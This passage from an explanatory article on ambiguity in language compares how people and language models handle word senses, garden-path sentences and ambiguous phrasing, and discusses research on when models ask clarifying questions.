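| SmolLM3-3B (2025) | 46.5 → 76.6 | 29.4 → 17.6 | 43.2 → 35.6 |

Scores fell on hardEN partly because it consists of examples that older systems trained on SemCor got wrong, and newer models trained on SemCor tend to make the same mistakes. But scores also fell on 42D, by as much as 33 points for Gemma, which the researchers attribute to common senses dominating the training data. The training would have looked successful for all three models if they had been tested only on the ordinary set.

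Teaching a model to compare the senses works better. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026), by the same researchers, used FEWS to train small models to give reasons for their choice. One version explained why the right sense fitted and why each of the others did not. The best scores from this approach were 78.5 on 42D and 54.2 on hardEN, well above those of the models in the table. Both approaches used FEWS, so having less common words in the training data is evidently not enough by itself, though the training differed in other ways too.

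The version with reasons for and against each sense needed about 10,000 examples, a tenth as many as a simpler version, and performed about as well. However, a larger model had to write the reasons first. These reasons were on average nearly 50 times as long as a plain definition, so a model trained to produce them also takes much longer to answer.

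## Sentences that mislead readers and models

A sentence can mislead a reader even when every word in it has its usual meaning. Here is how people typically read the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods".

1. "While the man hunted" sets the scene. "Hunted" can take an object but doesn't need one.
2. "The deer" comes next. Men hunt deer and no comma has ended the clause, so the reader takes the deer as what the man hunted.
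3. "Ran" needs a subject, but the reader has already used "the deer" as an object. The first reading fails here.
4. To repair it, the reader has to detach "the deer" from "hunted" and make it the subject of "ran". "Hunted" is left without an object, so the reader no longer knows what the man hunted.

A comma after "hunted" would have prevented the problem. Many readers seem to correct only part of their misreading, taking the deer as the subject of "ran" but still believing that the man hunted it. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people several versions of such sentences. Participants correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37.0% of questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?". The researchers counted "no" as the right answer to the second kind, although they acknowledge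 that the accurate answer is "not necessarily".

Changing "deer" to "child" raised accuracy more than reordering the sentence to remove the garden path, so grammar was not the main reason for the wrong answers. People evidently rely on what is plausible, and a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting it.

### Seven types of difficult sentence

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the test to 31 models and seven types of sentence, four of which are garden paths.

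| Type | Example | Question | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or subject | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No |
| Noun or verb | The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No |
| Object or clause | The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No |
| Hiring or hired | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No |
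| Nested clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher |
| Several negatives | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes |
| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No |

Each type also had a plain version without the difficulty, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". The next table shows accuracy for people and for GPT-5 (2025), run with little reasoning and with more.

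| Type | People | GPT-5, little reasoning | GPT-5, more reasoning | GPT-5, plain version, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or subject | 13.3% | 32% | 87% | 27% |
| Noun or verb | 18.5% | 45% | 81% | 80% |
| Object or clause | 29.7% | 45% | 92% | 53% |
| Hiring or hired | 41.7% | 65% | 94% | 98% |
| Nested clauses | 32.3% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Several negatives | 28.0% | 83% | 82% | 94% |
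| Similar nouns | 36.9% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

People averaged 28.3% on the difficult sentences. With little reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 93.7% on the last three types but only 46.8% on the garden-path sentences. More reasoning raised its garden-path average to about 88%. Few other models gained as much, and reasoning lowered the smallest models' scores.

A higher score on garden-path sentences doesn't always mean better understanding. On the hunting type, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50% and the 90-billion-parameter one scored 25%. But guessing on yes-no questions also scores 50% on average, so the smaller model may have understood no more than the larger one.

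### Why this is no simple win for models

People had much less chance than the models to check their reading. They saw each word by itself for 400 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100, and couldn't go back to reread. They then had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. The pace of 120 words a minute probably wasn't too fast, since it was about half the Durham students' normal reading speed. The models' prompts contained the whole sentence, the question and worked examples of the task. More reasoning also gave GPT-5 something like a chance to reread.

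The scoring also favours literal reading. Someone who writes "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" almost certainly means that people should take every head injury seriously. Literally, the sentence means that even the most trivial head injury can be ignored. A reader who answers "no" has repaired the sentence much as noisy-channel theory predicts and has probably understood the writer, but the answer is marked wrong. GPT-5's score of 83% shows that it is better at following the negatives, but is little evidence of whether it would understand the writer better.

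The plain versions help to separate garden-path errors from disagreements with the answer key. On the hunting sentences, people scored only 19.1% even on the plain version, and GPT-5 did slightly worse on it than on the garden path, so the misleading word order explains few of their "wrong" answers. GPT-5 scored only 53% when the policeman sentence read "saw that the lights were off", perhaps because seeing that lights are off normally involves seeing the lights. The other two types are better evidence of garden-path errors, because GPT-5's accuracy rose from 45% to 80% when "houses" was clearly a verb, and from 65% to 98% when the chef "was hired".

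### Discarding the first reading

Across all 31 models, accuracy differed from people's by an average of 17 points for garden paths and about 35 points for the other sentence types. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other types mainly strain working memory, which models have more of than people do, while garden paths require the reader to discard an interpretation, which may be hard for both. They did not test this idea.

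An experiment in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, October 2026) supports part of it. Ding gave open models a garden-path sentence followed by the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed". The models became more likely to treat the next noun ("the baby") as the object of "washed", as if they were still using the first reading of the deer sentence. After Ding corrected for the missing comma and the choice of verb, the effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer. Ding cites a 2006 study that found a similar effect in people, who completed such openings with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden path and 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma.

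The models compute their vectors for "the deer" before they process "ran" and don't revise them. Ding replaced those vectors with vectors from the version with a comma, in which the deer was never an object. This removed about 63% of the effect on average across nine models, and nearly all of it in the two largest. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" made almost no difference. The first reading therefore stays in the model's context even after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out.

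That still doesn't show that the leftover reading causes the wrong answers. Ding also asked the models questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", and the sentences that left a stronger trace of the first reading did not produce more wrong answers. GPT-5's results with more reasoning also suggest that a model can usually overcome the first reading if it can reason through the sentence.

Garden-path sentences make people read more slowly as well as less accurately. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers pressed a key to reveal each word. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", they spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". This is more than four times the delay from swapping two inner letters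 of a word, although the two delays were measured using different methods.

One theory ties such delays to surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words})$$

For GPT-2 (2019), the garden path raised surprisal by about 4 bits. In easier text, people take about 2 milliseconds longer per bit, so the theory predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues tested whether people are more surprised than models because people keep fewer possible readings in mind. They used a type of model in which they could set the number of readings from 1 to 1,000. Fewer readings produced longer predicted delays, but these were still far too short, even when the researchers removed the correct reading. Readers therefore seem to do extra work when their first reading of a sentence fails, such as rebuilding its structure,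 which surprisal doesn't capture.

### Why languages keep ambiguity

Ambiguous sentences cause trouble, but Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson argued in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* (2012) that ambiguity also makes communication more efficient, which could explain why languages keep it. Their first argument is that context usually provides much of the information a listener needs, so a fully explicit sentence would repeat it.

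Suppose a phrase has two meanings that are equally likely out of context. The listener then needs 1 bit of information to choose between them. If the situation makes one meaning 99% likely, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

Adding words to separate the meanings would take effort every time but help only about one time in a hundred. "The chef hired last month" is two words shorter than "the chef who was hired last month", and a listener who already knows about the new chef is unlikely to misunderstand the shorter version.

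The second argument is that ambiguity lets speakers reuse words that are easy to say and understand. Piantadosi and colleagues found that short, frequent words tend to have more meanings in English, German and Dutch. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since frequent words may gain meanings simply because people use them in more situations. The first argument doesn't depend on that evidence, but it holds only if the listener has the context. A language model that receives one short message often has much less context than the writer assumes.

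### Noticing a second meaning

In *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested 65 English speakers and three models from 2024 on ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard". Asked who had the beard, people chose the first of the two possible people (here the son) in about 27% of cases, and the models did so in about 10%. When "man" was changed to "woman", the models nearly always answered that the son had the beard, while people chose the answer that world knowledge suggested only 64% of the time. Everyone had to pick one answer, so the test can't show whether they noticed that the sentence had two readings.

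*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an early test of that skill with 1,645 examples. It identifies a sentence as ambiguous when different readings support different conclusions. For example, "The son had a beard" follows from the doctor sentence on one reading but not on the other. Human judges accepted 32% of the rewrites that GPT-4 (2023) produced to separate the meanings, compared with 90% of the rewrites in the collection.

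In later tests in Chinese, models were also poor at the simpler task of saying whether a sentence is ambiguous. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous sentences, with a clear rewrite for each meaning. One sentence can mean either that a man's father had surgery or that the father performed it. Eight language models judged between 38% and 66% of the test sentences correctly, and many of their errors came from calling clear sentences ambiguous. Because each ambiguous sentence has at least two rewrites, clear sentences probably outnumber ambiguous ones by about two to one. A program that always answered "clear" would then do at least as well as the best of the eight models.

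Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller classifier on this collection, and it scored 94.7%. Sentence length was one of its inputs, and writers often make a sentence clear by adding words, so it may have learned clues specific to the collection. Giving the language models similar labelled examples also helped. DeepSeek-R1's F1 score, averaged over ambiguous and clear sentences, rose from 62.6 to 87.0.

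Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a larger collection of 5,712 short sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous. Twelve models that had to answer only "yes" or "no" scored between 43% and 63%, and only two of them beat the 58% that a program would get by always answering "no". Some models gave nearly the same answer to everything. Step-by-step reasoning made most models' answers more balanced but left many errors. Mo and colleagues describe three kinds in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B (2025):

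- It missed the second meaning. It saw only "the gardener who tends the garden" in a phrase that can also mean "tend to the garden's gardener".
- It found the wrong ambiguity. It called a clear sentence ambiguous because people might disagree about what counts as scientific evidence.
- It found both meanings but then dismissed one. It noticed that a phrase could mean "all the damaged machines" or "the completely damaged machines", decided that the first was more natural, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous.

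A translation test suggests that instruction tuning hides some of what a model learned in pretraining. The phrase 保护主人的猫 can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B (2024) gave the first meaning in 40% of 50 translations and the second in 42%. The instruction-tuned version always gave the first, while the tuned version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B always gave the second.

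Neither Chinese study measured how often ordinary readers notice the ambiguity. The scores compare models with native speakers who wrote or checked the labels, and who were therefore looking for second meanings. Someone reading quickly for the gist would probably miss many of those meanings too. The third kind of error also resembles normal reading, in which people settle on the more likely meaning and move on.

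### Asking what the user meant

When the context doesn't settle the meaning, a model should ask. Wu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a shopping assistant to "return the phone and computer accessories I purchased last month". The customer may want to return a phone or only phone accessories, and a short question would prevent an expensive mistake.

Language models rarely ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, the newest from 2025, on 1,000 questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, however, even the models that sought clarification most often responded with a clarifying question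 to only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for giving an answer, though they did not test this.

Telling a model to ask whenever it detects ambiguity would lead to unnecessary questions, because most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Each unnecessary question gives up some of the effort that ambiguity saves. As with the confidence thresholds for classifiers, whether to ask depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with a question. To use invented numbers, an assistant that is 80% sure of its reading should still ask if a wrong return is 20 times as bad as a question. For "Who played Annie?", it could list the three films instead of asking.

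A clarifying question also has to address the actual ambiguity. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the grammar left unclear who had cried. The model detected an ambiguity, but its question was about why the person had cried, so the answer would not have helped.

In *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), Tang, Tomov and colleagues argue that what counts as ambiguous should depend on the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", to which the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question is ambiguous for a model that has learned both answers, but not for one that has learned only about the later film. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) similarly treated a question as ambiguous for a model if the model became much more certain after rewriting the question in a more specific form.

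Tang and colleagues define $W$ as the set of all correct answers to a question and $M$ as the subset that a particular model can give. The model should decline to answer if $M$ is empty, answer if $M$ contains one item, and ask a clarifying question if $M$ contains more than one. To estimate $M$, their method has the model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to the more specific question. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" should produce "Sterling Holloway" again.

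The method was the best at recovering the set of answers in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It was also the best overall at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. Just telling the models the rule made little difference. But a model that consistently makes the same mistake can still pass the check.

The rule describes what a model can do with its knowledge, which may not be what the user needs. If the user meant the 1967 film and the model has learned only the 2016 cast, under the rule it should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without a clarifying question. That is hard to avoid if the model has never encountered the older film. But a model may have learned that the film exists and not who voiced the snake, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that $M$ leaves out such cases. The model could still help by naming the film its answer refers to, so the user can see the misunderstanding.
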